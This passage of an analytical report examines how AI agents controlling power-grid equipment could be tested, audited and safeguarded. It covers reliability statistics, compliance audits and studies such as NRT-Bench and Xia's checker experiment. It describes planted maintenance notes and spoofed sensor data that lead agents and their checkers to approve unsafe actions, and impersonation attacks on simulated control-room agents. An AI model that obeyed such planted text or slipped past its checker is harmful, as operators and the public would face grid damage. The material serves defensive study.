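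These targets apply to functions the operator relies on for safety. If separate relays protect the lines from the voltage agent's mistakes, the agent can have a much weaker target.

Developers rarely provide this kind of proof. Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that IEC 61508 sets a reliability target for a safety function but does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its share of that target. The standard recommends development methods instead. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate reliability at the highest levels.

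### The classic arguments about software

The problem is older than machine learning. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a requirement of one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. A single copy would take 1.14 million years on average to fail once, and a test of 10,000 copies would still take 114 years. Repairing bugs as they appear would not shorten this enough. Extrapolating from the failure record of one experimental program, Butler and Finelli estimated that it would need 23 repairs and that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

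*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates how much confidence a period of failure-free operation justifies. If an observer starts with no opinion about the software's reliability and it then runs for t hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, for example, the probability of another 1,000 without failure is 50%.

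To claim much more than that, the observer needs other good reasons to trust the software. A vendor's track record is a weak reason. If the observer starts with the same ignorance about the vendor, then after n successes in n projects, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight sound models in a row, the ninth has a 90% chance of being sound, and even that figure assumes that the ninth is similar to the others.

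Simulation can shorten the testing. Butler and Finelli accept that testers could verify very high reliability in a slow system if they can test it much faster than it runs. Suppose a model plans a town's pumping once a day. Thirty million hours contain 1.25 million daily plans, and a simulator that checked one every tenth of a second would finish in about 35 hours. The voltage agent makes 12 decisions an hour, so testers would need to simulate 360 million decisions. At one second each, this would take about 11 years on one computer or six weeks on 100.

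But the test needs 1.25 million realistic days, and ten years of records contain only about 3,650. The rest would come from assumptions about weather, demand and equipment faults. Someone also has to judge whether each plan was safe. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge that cheaper computers have made very long tests feasible, but argue that doubts about the test set-up and how results are judged then limit what anyone can claim. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them, because the achievable level depends on the system and the evidence.

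### When test conditions differ from use

According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the rule of three applies only under certain conditions. Future inputs must follow the same distribution as the test inputs, the probability of failure must stay constant, someone must notice every failure, and the software must carry nothing over from one test to the next. Conventional software often fails to meet these conditions too, but they are harder to meet with learned systems.

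Wiesbrock illustrates the first condition with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures an accuracy of (900 × 95% + 100 × 85%)/1,000, or 94%. A tester who reverses the proportions gets 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy in use there would be 90.7%. Both testers calculated correctly, but their results differ from the accuracy in use because their samples had different proportions of cats and dogs.

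Random testing can miss failures that occur only in rare conditions. Suppose a drought coincides with a pipe repair on one day in 1,000, and the pumping model fails on half of those days. A random test of 300 days has a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of including any such day. A tester who knows about this combination could instead simulate 300 days with both a drought and a repair, see about 150 failures, and weight the result by how often such days occur. These failures would occur on 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.05%, of all days.

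Wiesbrock wants testers to do this weighting systematically. They would describe the conditions in which the system operates, estimate how often each occurs and how they depend on one another, and draw test cases from those estimates. He develops the method for driverless trains, with tracks, signals and weather as the conditions. In his experiments, even rough estimates gave significantly better results than covering combinations of conditions without regard to frequency.

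Testing can only cover conditions that somebody has thought of. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

AI agents with memory also make it hard to meet the condition that nothing carries over from one input to the next. For software that remembers earlier inputs, Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything between one full reset and the next as a single input. If an agent keeps last month's maintenance notes in memory and runs for weeks without a reset, the thousands of decisions it makes may count as one test.

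### Updates, drift and attackers

If the vendor replaces the agent's model every month, each version runs for about 730 hours. Even a month without failures gives an upper bound of 3/730, or 0.0041 failures an hour. That bound is compatible with a failure every ten days and is about 41,000 times higher than the 10⁻⁷ target. Pooling failure-free records from 100 identical sites would still leave it more than 400 times too high.

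Months of operation under earlier versions of a system can't simply be added to the current version's record. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about bug fixes in 1993. They argued that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and the only way they saw to gain high confidence in a fix was to run the repaired software for a long time. Engineers can sometimes show that a change to an ordinary program affects only one part of it. This is harder after retraining a model, because developers do not know what its individual parameters mean.

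A vendor can rerun old tests on a new version, but it cannot rerun years of operation. If the new version passes the same 3,000 representative tests as the last one, the same 0.1% bound on the failure rate applies, provided the vendor did not train it on those tests.

Drift can undermine old evidence even when nobody changes the software. If the agent made 3,000 sound decisions in January, the result applies to the network as it was then. Drift may leave no entry in the change log, so the auditor may not know when the old evidence stopped applying unless someone has monitored the model between audits.

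Attackers break the assumptions differently, because they choose their inputs. Suppose one maintenance note in a billion contains wording that makes the agent ignore its voltage limit. A test with a million random notes would almost certainly miss it. The utility could then correctly claim a failure rate below three in a million for ordinary notes, even though anyone who discovered the wording could use it every day.

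Ladkin and Littlewood mention a similar danger in a footnote. Some critical programs have a maintenance mode in which their normal function fails, and a particular combination of inputs switches it on. An insider who knew the combination could keep the program out of service almost continually. For image recognition, Wiesbrock cites work suggesting that people can always find inputs that fool the system. Operators can hire testers to search for such inputs, but if the testers find none, that result depends on their skill and effort, so no version of 3/n can convert it into a failure rate.

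### Ten operators and one model

Suppose ten operators each use AI that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If all ten use the same model and every failure comes from a flaw that affects all ten sites at once, the chance is 1%, or roughly three or four days a year.

Ten separate audits could not distinguish these cases, because each auditor would find the same 1% failure rate. The average number of operators failing on a given day would also be the same, 0.1. The difference matters when operators rely on their neighbours for spare power or emergency crews. Even a small shared flaw greatly raises the probability that all ten fail together. If only one in a hundred of each operator's failures came from the shared model, that probability would be at least 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁴.

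Buying from different vendors should help, but it does not guarantee that their systems will fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran a million inputs through them. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for every program. Suppose two programs each fail on a random half of the hardest 2% of inputs and never on the rest. Each fails on 1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of inputs. Instead, both fail on 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5%, which is fifty times as many.

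The experiment used conventional programs, so it does not provide a figure for AI models. But a stuck voltage sensor could well be a hard input for several vendors' models, and only testing those models on the same cases would show whether it is.

Testing for joint failures has the same limit as testing for single ones. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably not produce a joint failure. An engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would estimate the joint failure rate at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour, when it is actually 10⁻⁷.

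### The comparison with conventional software

These limits on testing also largely apply to the software that already runs the grid, as a defender of AI automation could point out. Butler and Finelli, like Littlewood and Strigini, were writing about conventional programs, and nobody has put a control-room system through 3,400 years of testing.

Testing can also support modest claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. An AI system that replaces an error-prone manual task may not need an extreme reliability target. Three thousand representative decisions without a failure would support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000, which the operator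 could compare with its staff's record.

Conventional software has an advantage when the target is strict, because engineers can get more evidence from sources other than tests. They can keep a safety program small, read it, leave it unchanged for years and sometimes prove properties of it. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that a nuclear protection system can in principle consist of a few lines of code with no operating system. They also cautioned that the profession had collected little evidence on how often its proofs are wrong. A large conventional program may be almost as hard to vouch for as an AI model, so the advantage applies mainly to small, stable programs.

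### The limiter argument

Operators can put one of those small programs between the AI and the equipment. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing systems that do not need extremely reliable software. They cited British nuclear guidelines under which no one could claim a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. The rest of the protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

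Suppose the voltage agent issues fewer than one dangerous command per 1,000 hours. About 3,000 failure-free hours, or 125 days, would support that claim. Suppose also that a separate limiter checks each command and fails to stop fewer than one in 10,000 dangerous ones. Supporting that claim would take 30,000 failure-free tests. The rate of dangerous commands that reach the transformer is then below 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁷ an hour. If the operator has 95% confidence in each figure, it can have at least 90% confidence in both. A few months of operation and the limiter tests would therefore support a target that would take 3,400 years to test on a single system.

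The limiter also reduces the problem of updates. For a model that changes every month, with an upper bound of 0.0041 failures an hour, the combined figure would be about 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is four times the target instead of 41,000 times. The agent's reliability still matters, because if drift makes it issue ten times as many dangerous commands, ten times as many will get through.

This multiplication is valid only if the limiter is just as reliable when the agent issues a dangerous command as it is at other times. If the two share a voltage sensor, and a stuck sensor causes one in ten of the agent's dangerous commands, the combined rate could be as high as 10⁻³ × 0.1, or 10⁻⁴ an hour, a thousand times the rate the multiplication gives. The limiter should therefore have its own sensor, and preferably its own hardware and power supply. The agent, and anyone who takes control of it, must be unable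 to change the limiter's settings.

An attacker could make the agent send dangerous commands continually, so the limiter should be simple enough for engineers to check every case. If the limiter reads the voltage as one of 4,096 values and the transformer has 33 tap positions, a computer could test all 135,168 combinations within minutes. This would show that the limiter applies its rule correctly. Engineers would still have to check that the rule is right and that the sensor works.

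The argument is strongest when engineers can express the danger as a limit on something measurable, and when rejecting a command leaves the equipment in a safe state. Holding a transformer at its present tap position is often safe, at least for long enough to hand control back to the older automatic system. The argument is weaker when the AI causes harm by failing to act. If the pumping model never starts the pumps, there is no command to reject, so the limiter would need the authority to start them itself when the reservoir runs low. A maintenance agent that keeps postponing an inspection may never cross a measurable limit until the pump breaks. Sometimes there is no safe state. If the only way to block a dangerous action is to disconnect a line, a false alarm can cause the blackout that the limiter was supposed to prevent.

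## What studies of audits have found

An auditor could determine by ordinary inspection whether a limiter has its own voltage sensor, but how far anyone should rely on the result depends on how well ordinary inspections work. Two academic studies have examined the grid's security rules and how auditors apply them, and FERC publishes yearly reports on what its own auditors find, though very little of this evidence concerns AI.

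### Problems that perfect compliance leaves in place

*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra et al., 2020) examined what could still go wrong in an organisation that followed a security standard exactly. It covered three American standards: IRS Publication 1075, which protects tax records; PCI DSS, the payment card industry's rules for card data; and CIP-007-6, NERC's standard on the security of individual machines. NIST told the researchers that such documents were not written as checklists. The researchers still read the standards as checklists because all four compliance experts they consulted had seen auditors use them that way.

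Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security, each read the tax standard alone, line by line, and logged any phrase that could lead to poor security. The others then recorded whether they had found the same problem and whether they agreed with it, and the group discarded any issue that someone objected to. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.815, and anything above 0.8 counts as high. Smaller teams then read the other two standards and scored about 0.80.

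The researchers estimated how often each issue would cause trouble, from "unlikely" to "frequent", and how severe the result would be, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They combined the two estimates into a risk level using a matrix from a US Army risk manual. They ended up with 148 issues.

| Standard | Controls | Extremely high risk | High | Moderate | Low | Total issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
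| IRS Publication 1075 | 309 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 34 | 81 |
| PCI DSS 3.2 | 851 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 16 | 46 |
| NERC CIP-007-6 | 79 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 21 |

Stevens and colleagues judged the NERC standard the strongest of the three, both qualitatively and quantitatively. It has the fewest issues, but it is also by far the shortest. Per 100 controls, however, it has about 27 issues, compared with 26 for the tax standard and 5 for the card standard. This comparison is crude because controls vary in size.

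Of the 148 issues, 76 were processes that a standard left too vague to carry out securely, 45 were rules that could expose data if an organisation followed them as written, and 24 were ambiguous phrases. The last three were rules that nobody could enforce. For example, the tax standard requires physical protections such as guards and badge readers, which makes little sense for staff who work from home.

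In CIP-007-6, seven of the 21 issues involved terms such as "when feasible" or "unnecessary", which the standard doesn't define. None of the 21 passages named who was responsible for the task. The standard also asks utilities to keep security logs for only 90 days, although a skilled intruder can stay inside a network for years. The researchers gave their highest rating to the lack of a rule that utilities try security patches in a test environment before installing them on live equipment. They said they had found no such rule anywhere in the CIP standards. That claim seems too broad today, because CIP-010-4 requires high-impact control centres to test changes in advance, where technically feasible.

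Two sections of the card standard required assessors to carry out extra checks if a company had certain optional safeguards, including automated monitoring. A company could therefore avoid the checks by not installing the safeguards. Stevens and colleagues rated this a low risk, but an AI rule that required auditors to examine drift monitoring only where an operator had chosen to install it would give operators the same reason not to install it.

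### What the experts confirmed

The four experts assessed 49 of the 148 issues, a selection that favoured the most serious. They confirmed 36, meaning that they had seen the problem or its effects. They called another ten plausible and rejected three.

The share of issues that experts confirmed differed greatly between the standards. The experts on tax and card data confirmed 35 of their 40 issues. The NERC expert, who had 20 years' experience of assessing power systems and had helped to write many of the CIP standards, confirmed one of nine, called seven plausible and rejected one. He confirmed the problem with the 90-day logs and agreed that tasks without a named owner cause trouble. NERC had blamed confusion over who owned which task when it penalised Duke Energy for 127 violations between 2015 and 2018.

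The expert gave a good reason for doubting the rest of the findings. The researchers had asked him to imagine a utility that followed only CIP-007-6, and he said he could not, because the other CIP standards cover some of its gaps. He may have been lenient towards rules he helped to write, but *How to Hack Compliance*, a companion paper on the study's methods, acknowledges that the research team had little experience of industrial control systems. The study is therefore better evidence that these problems could occur on the grid than that they do occur.

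Two officials from New York City's cybersecurity agency dismissed a gap in the tax standard because their agency always encrypts whole tax records. The standard did not require this encryption, so the city was safer than compliance alone would have made it, and another agency could pass the same audit without encrypting whole records.

### Whether anyone fixed the flaws

When Stevens and colleagues tried to report their findings, they discovered that no channel existed for flaws in a standard. They contacted the IRS nine times in three months and got only automatic replies. US-CERT, the federal computer emergency team, turned them away because their "patches" did not belong to a specific piece of software. The teams at NIST and the non-profit MITRE that catalogue software vulnerabilities replied that compliance documents were not their responsibility. About half of the issues in the IRS standard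 came from a section copied from an old NIST catalogue, which NIST had since revised twice.

The card industry responded better. Its working group said it had already changed the draft of version 4 to cover an organisation's whole network, not just the part that holds card data. It was also considering the comments on ambiguous wording.

The NERC expert promised to raise the findings in future working groups and warned that a revision would take years. His warning was correct, as CIP-007-6 is still in force in October 2026 and electric utilities must still follow the wording that the researchers criticised.

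The rules FERC approved in March 2026 may help with two of the problems. According to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*, FERC told NERC to keep proper oversight when utilities use alternatives to a required measure, which could narrow the "when feasible" loophole. FERC also approved CIP-003-11, which adds password rules for remote users and intrusion detection at low-impact sites. This may address the NERC expert's worry that attackers could use public information to find the sites with the fewest required safeguards. T&D World does not link either change to the study.

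### What people who work with the audits report

*The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin et al., 2025) reports interviews with 22 people who had direct experience of implementing, auditing or writing NERC's CIP standards. The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn, industry mailing lists and personal contacts, did not pay them, and interviewed each for about an hour between May and July 2024. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into themes, with an average agreement of 0.91. The researchers report that no new themes appeared after the 14th interview.

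The participants had worked with the standards for 15 years on average. Nineteen had implemented them, 11 had helped to write them, ten had been consultants and eight had been auditors. Many had held several of these roles, and seven of the eight auditors had also implemented the standards. The results therefore lean towards the views of people who do the work of compliance, as Sahin and colleagues acknowledge.

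| Stage | What participants reported | Number (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing | It is unclear which incidents utilities must report | 22 |
| Implementing | Utilities lack the money and staff to implement the rules well | 18 |
| Implementing | Detailed rules go out of date and can then weaken security | 16 |
| Implementing | The rules allow no deviation at all | 14 |
| Auditing | Preparing for an audit takes a great deal of time | 22 |
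| Auditing | Some auditors with an office IT background lack essential knowledge of OT | 16 |
| Auditing | The effort of preparation exceeds its value to security | 10 |
| Writing | The need for consensus makes revision slow | 17 |
| Writing | Drafting teams of volunteers cause delays | 7 |
| Writing | Some drafting team members may lack the expertise | 6 |

These numbers show how many people raised a point, and the interviewer skipped questions that did not fit a person's job. A low count does not mean everyone else disagreed.

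Nineteen participants described most of the rules as prescriptive, meaning they specify exact steps. This makes it easier for utilities and auditors to agree on what counts as compliance, but the steps become outdated. One participant mentioned the password rule, which requires a mix of character types and so rules out the long, simple passphrases that many security specialists now prefer. Newer standards, such as the one on suppliers, set a goal and let the utility choose the method. Fourteen participants said utilities could find these standards difficult, and six said the standards led to long disputes with auditors over interpretation. Large utilities tend to like the freedom, while small ones often want NERC to tell them exactly what to do.

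Preparing for an audit can take a great deal of work. One participant knew a company that had spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence, and 16 said that some utilities take people away from operations and maintenance to do it. Nine described mock audits. In one, a participant plays a harsh auditor and then an overly friendly one, "to get them talking about stuff they should not be talking about". Interviews are one of the few ways an auditor can find out what the documents don't show, so if staff have rehearsed, the auditor may learn mostly what the utility wanted to say.

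The complaints about auditors' knowledge are more serious for AI. Participants described auditors who assumed that because they understood firewalls, they also understood industrial control systems. Some utilities spent audit time teaching them the basics. Nearly all of the participants had been audited, so they may have exaggerated the problem, but 20 of the 22, including former auditors, considered an auditor's knowledge of the field very important.

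A new standard can take two to four years to come into force. CIP-015, which covers monitoring inside networks, took only about a year to write because FERC had ordered it. One participant thought the drafters had not understood how hard the standard would be for utilities. Six participants wanted more people from utilities on the drafting teams and fewer from vendors. Another participant had seen small utilities send people to drafting meetings only to keep low-impact systems out of a standard.

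### The improvements they propose

Fifteen participants wanted NERC to update old and overly detailed rules, 13 wanted longer deadlines for tasks such as patching, and ten wanted auditors to judge a utility's security as a whole instead of penalising each small lapse. Fourteen discussed longer gaps between audits for utilities with good records, which NERC's oversight plans already allow.

Sahin and colleagues also propose that each standard set an outcome, with a separate guide giving optional step-by-step instructions for small utilities. Software would collect more of the evidence, and auditors with an IT background would receive training in OT. Expert panels would issue interim guidance between revisions, so that utilities would not have to wait years for an answer about new technology.

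Their most ambitious proposal is risk-based auditing, in which auditors spend their time where a failure would do the most harm. Twelve participants saw promise in it. Six said that an auditor who has never worked at a utility may be unable to tell a negligible risk from a serious one. Risk-based auditing would therefore make the shortage of knowledgeable auditors a bigger problem. Sahin and colleagues did not test any of these proposals, so the interviews show that people in the industry want them but not that they would improve security.

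### What FERC's auditors catch

FERC's 2025 audits found that operators had left some generators out of their totals. The audits also found two groups of problems, both involving outside companies.

In the first group, operators had handed compliance work to contractors and failed to check it. One had hired a firm to keep its firewall rules up to date, but the firm never finished the job, and unneeded inbound and outbound connections stayed open. Another relied on a vendor to test its door control system every 24 months, and the vendor missed the deadline. A third relied entirely on a contractor to scan its systems for weaknesses, interpret the results and decide what to repair first. The auditors found these security failures through documents and interviews.

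The second group concerned cloud services. One operator ran its door system on a cloud provider's software, and another used a cloud service to verify people who signed in remotely. Neither had a written agreement dividing responsibilities with its provider, and neither could show that it met the rules on personnel and configuration changes. FERC staff doubt that any operator could, because it may be unable to confirm background checks on a cloud provider's employees, and the provider often hides the details needed for a configuration baseline. Even so, some vendors had advertised their services as CIP compliant.

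The cloud cases, the closest parallel to AI in the 2025 report, show that an audit can flag a new technology without being able to assess it. FERC staff write that the standards "simply do not contemplate" cloud services, but the auditors noticed them because the general rules still applied. The auditors established that the operators could not prove compliance, but not whether the door system was more or less secure in the cloud than in the operator's own building.

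FERC has published the lessons from its 2026 audits. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, an account by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that they include AI tool access under CIP-004-7, the standard on personnel and access. This suggests that auditors have begun to raise AI without a standard written for it. A finding about access can prevent some harm, for example if a tool can reach information it should not have, but it would not show whether the tool's answers are right.

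The 2025 report also lists nearly 80 lessons from 2017 to 2024, none of which mentions AI. Lessons about identifying and rating systems appear in six of those eight years. In 2017, FERC staff told operators to count all the generation they owned when rating their systems, and in 2025 staff found that some operators had left out small generators. Ampyx Cyber reports a similar problem in the 2026 audits, which found shared control centres with a low rating.

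The overall verdict has barely changed either. Randolph (2019), in *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission staff issue report based on Critical Infrastructure Protection*, reported that most of the protections FERC staff examined met the requirements. Akin Gump's *FERC Staff Provides Lessons Learned from Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard Audits* gives the same result for 2021, with some potential violations, and FERC's announcements for 2023 and 2024 use similar words. We can't tell from these reports whether audited operators improve, because FERC audits only a few operators each year and does not name them. The repeated mistakes may come from companies it had never audited before.

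### Whether audits reduce breaches

A fall in successful attacks would be the best evidence for audits. The best-known case against them is the American retailer Target, which auditors certified under the payment card standard in September 2013, two months before a massive data theft. Stevens and colleagues rightly cite it to show that compliant organisations can suffer breaches, but we cannot estimate from one case how many breaches the standard prevented at other retailers.

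Some of the evidence is favourable. A 2019 evaluation by Clark-Ginsberg and Slayton, described by Sahin and colleagues, found that the CIP standards had mitigated many cyber risks and left the grid better prepared. Another evaluation attributed better procedures and greater awareness across utilities to the standards. Research on ISO 27001 reports better risk management but also a heavy demand on resources. All 22 people interviewed by Sahin and colleagues, including those who complained most about the audits, said that the CIP standards provide a baseline of security. The standards probably did some good, but these results concern the standards more than the audits, and better procedures do not necessarily reduce breaches.

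Measuring the effect of audits on breaches would be hard. Suppose that 2% of unaudited operators suffer a serious breach each year and that audits halve this to 1%. Researchers would need about 2,300 years of operation from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 operators in each group, the study would last about 23 years.

Finding a fair comparison group would also be hard. The CIP standards are mandatory, and the operators with the fewest obligations are those whose failure would matter least, so attackers may treat them differently. Researchers could compare control centres just above and just below the 1,500-megawatt threshold for medium impact. But there may be few of them, and FERC's auditors keep finding operators that have misclassified themselves.

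The breach records are unreliable. Every interviewee said that utilities do not know which incidents they must report. One pointed out that hundreds or thousands of break-in attempts occur every day, so a utility could report a large number of insignificant attempts or nothing at all. An audit that improved a utility's monitoring would uncover more incidents, which could make its security appear to have declined in the statistics.

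### What AI would worsen and what it would leave unchanged

The two academic studies did not examine AI, so the following is inference from what they found about conventional systems.

AI would probably make vague wording in standards more harmful. The tax standard calls for a review after a "significant change" without defining the term, and utilities already argue about the meaning of "programmable". A utility with the voltage agent would have to decide whether a new model, a reworded instruction or a new source of maintenance notes counts as a significant change. Such changes happen often, so the utility would have many more opportunities to choose the convenient answer.

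Slow revision of standards would matter more for the same reason. A model that the vendor replaces every month would have been replaced dozens of times before a new standard applied. A standard that sets a goal would stay useful longer than one that describes a particular kind of model, but the interviews suggest that small utilities would struggle with it.

The rule that every lapse is a violation fits AI especially badly. One participant complained that a utility with 99.9% success in patching is still out of compliance. An AI agent that gets 99.9% of 105,000 decisions right each year still makes about 105 mistakes. No utility could use the agent if each mistake counted as a violation, but if none counted, auditors would have no basis for judging its decisions. A workable standard would have to state a tolerable error rate, and auditors would then need statistical methods that checklist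 audits don't require.

AI would also add a third subject to the two that auditors already find hard to combine. An auditor who knows office IT and has learned about substations would need to judge whether a vendor tested its AI model under realistic conditions. Few people know all three fields, so regional bodies would probably have to send teams of specialists, which would make audits more expensive.

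Supervising outside companies would also get harder. Anyone who checked the firewall that the contractor neglected could see the unnecessary rules, but if a vendor neglected to test its model with faulty sensors, the utility might see nothing wrong until a sensor failed. If the vendor also ran the model in its own cloud, the utility would face the problems that FERC found in 2025 in addition to those from the model.

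Many of the familiar failures have little to do with AI. Operators will still miscount their generators and vendors miss the deadline for testing the doors. Audits catch these mistakes now and should continue to, including on the servers that run AI. A utility that neglected these checks in response to AI would be worse off.

Paperwork is the one weakness that AI might reduce. Twelve participants wanted simpler ways to collect evidence, and Sahin and colleagues suggest research on AI-driven reporting tools. If such a tool saved even half of the 2,000 hours that one company spent, the company's staff could return to security work sooner. But a language model assembling the evidence could also invent a date on which someone lost access to a control room. An invented date looks the same as a real one in a spreadsheet, so the auditor would have to check the door system's own records.

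## What experiments show about AI systems and their human supervisors

An auditor who checks an AI-written spreadsheet against the door system's own records is using evidence that the AI did not supply. Recent experiments suggest that people who supervise AI systems, and programs that check them, also need such evidence. Researchers ran most of these experiments in simulators or on small test plants, where they could cause a fault on purpose and knew the right answer. This makes it possible to ask whether an auditor who checked only access, logging and change approval would have found the fault.

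### Attack detectors on test plants

Some operators use machine-learning detectors that learn the normal pattern of sensor readings and raise an alarm when readings deviate from it. Researchers often test these detectors on data from SWaT, a miniature six-stage water-treatment plant in Singapore that purifies about five gallons a minute. Its best-known dataset includes 41 staged attacks, according to *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026).

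Attack detectors that do the same job can differ widely in accuracy. *SRLR* (2025) compared several on a system that keeps a power grid's frequency steady. One neural network detected 99% of the attack data, and 99% of its alarms were correct. Another detected 67%, and 77% of its alarms were false.

Both detectors could run on a patched server with restricted access and an approved change record, so the auditor would pass both. The worse one might even look better in the audit records, because it would give staff more alerts to investigate and document, and the attacks it missed would produce no alerts.

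A good score on a test plant may not carry over to a real one. In the SWaT test data that *SRLR* describes, about 12% of the points came from attacks. On that data, a detector that flags 99% of manipulated readings and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones would be correct in about 93% of its alarms. In a plant where someone manipulates one reading in 100,000, only about one in 1,000 of its alarms would be correct. If the detector checked one reading a second, staff would get about 864 false alarms a day and would probably soon stop investigating them.

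If false readings get into a detector's training data, it may learn to treat them as normal, and the change log would show only an authorised retraining. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) considers detectors that several sites train together. It notes that researchers had not tested them on SWaT and similar rigs against coordinated false data that stays within physically plausible limits.

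### An AI agent and a checker that share false data

Many designs for grid agents add a program that simulates each proposed action and blocks the unsafe ones. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested what happens when the agent and this checker rely on the same incorrect information about the grid.

The experiment used a simulated local network with 26 solar installations. Groups of installations submitted requests to export more power, which raises the voltage, and the checker had to reject any request that would raise it more than 5% above its nominal level. Xia then altered the readings from the solar equipment in a way that standard error detection seldom catches. Under this attack, the checker approved 95% of the unsafe requests.

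A second checker added readings from four smart meters that the attacker could not alter and recalculated the voltage from them. It approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests. It also rejected 22% of the safe ones, although every safe request in the test was within about 1% of the limit. When Xia tailored the attack to each checker, this one approved 20% of the unsafe requests. A more conventional checker, which blended the same meter readings into its general estimate of the network, approved 78%.

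The auditor would see nothing wrong in the log, which would show that an agent with a valid account proposed an action and a separate program tested and approved it. If the attacker had broken into the solar vendor's cloud, the utility's own access records might also look normal. The same failure can happen without an attacker, since a single wrong entry about how a solar unit is connected can mislead both the agent and the checker. But an auditor could have found the weakness in an afternoon, without any statistics, by asking where the checker gets its voltages. A limiter that shares the agent's sensor has the same problem.

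Xia also let language models make the requests. The models often compared the estimate with the smart meters without being told to, but a planted note or a mislabelled connection still led them to approve unsafe actions. The enforced checker blocked nearly all of these actions.

Xia deliberately made the test hard. The attacker controlled all the solar readings and knew the utility's model of its network. The unsafe requests would have pushed the voltage to between 5.05% and 6.5% above nominal, which exceeds the limit but does not necessarily damage anything. The 95% failure rate therefore applies to difficult cases with a capable attacker, and is weak evidence of how often customers would notice a problem.

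### Agents in simulated grids

When a simulated grid is badly short of voltage support, the power-flow calculation may have no solution, and engineers then look for changes that restore one. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on this task. The models could adjust generator voltages, switch equipment in or out and move transformer taps, much like the voltage agent in the earlier example. Each model faced 46 cases on each of two networks, in three set-ups. The table gives the success rates of four models on the smaller network.

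| Model | Fixed plan without feedback | One agent with simulation tools | Three cooperating roles with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.8% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.4% | 63.0% | 15.2% |

Claude Opus 5 solved fewer than half of the cases in one set-up and all of them in another. A utility that recorded only the model's version would miss this difference. DeepSeek V3.2 did much worse when three roles shared the work, largely because it failed to return its answers in the required format. Adding a reviewing role cost more and sometimes made the results worse here, even though it looks like a safeguard in a design document.

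By the rule of three, a perfect score on 46 cases is compatible with a failure rate of about 6%, even if the cases are representative. Mansutti and colleagues also left voltage limits out of the definition of success, which is a serious omission for an agent whose job is to control voltage. An agent could pass while parts of the network stayed outside the normal range.

Other tests gave quite different results. The agent in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) fully repaired 17 of 39 faulty networks, and its success rate fell from 61.5% on the smallest to 23.1% on the largest. *Grid-Agent* (2025), which tested its own system, reports 100% success for several older models. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, so a statement that an agent passed a grid benchmark is almost worthless as audit evidence unless the auditor knows which benchmark and set-up were used.

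*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* counted a repair as successful only if a new simulation confirmed it, regardless of what the agent claimed. An auditor who read the agent's log might accept a claim of success that a simulation would have shown to be false.

Mansutti and colleagues ran each case only once because the whole evaluation already cost about $978 in model fees. Their simulator always gives the same result for the same action, but a language model's choices vary, so an agent that solved a case might fail it on a second attempt.

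### AI operators under attack

In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) replaced the staff of a simulated nuclear control room with five AI agents. One had final command, others ran parts of the plant, and one gave independent safety advice. Attackers could send messages while posing as regulators, managers or suppliers. The simulator stopped as soon as the plant lost one of six critical safety functions.

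Four language models each faced the same 149 attack sessions, and the simulated plant lost a safety function in 8.7% to 12.1% of them, depending on the model. The simulator had several controls that an auditor would look for. Fixed rules classified every action by its importance, and high-impact actions needed approval from a simulated human console. Tamper-evident logs recorded each message and its effect. The logs would have let an investigator trace a failure to the message that caused it, but they did not prevent the failure.

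Adding defences did not reliably reduce successful attacks. The same set of filters, or the same safety adviser, reduced them on one model and increased them on another. An auditor who confirmed that a utility had installed a recommended filter would still need to know whether anyone had tested it with that utility's model.

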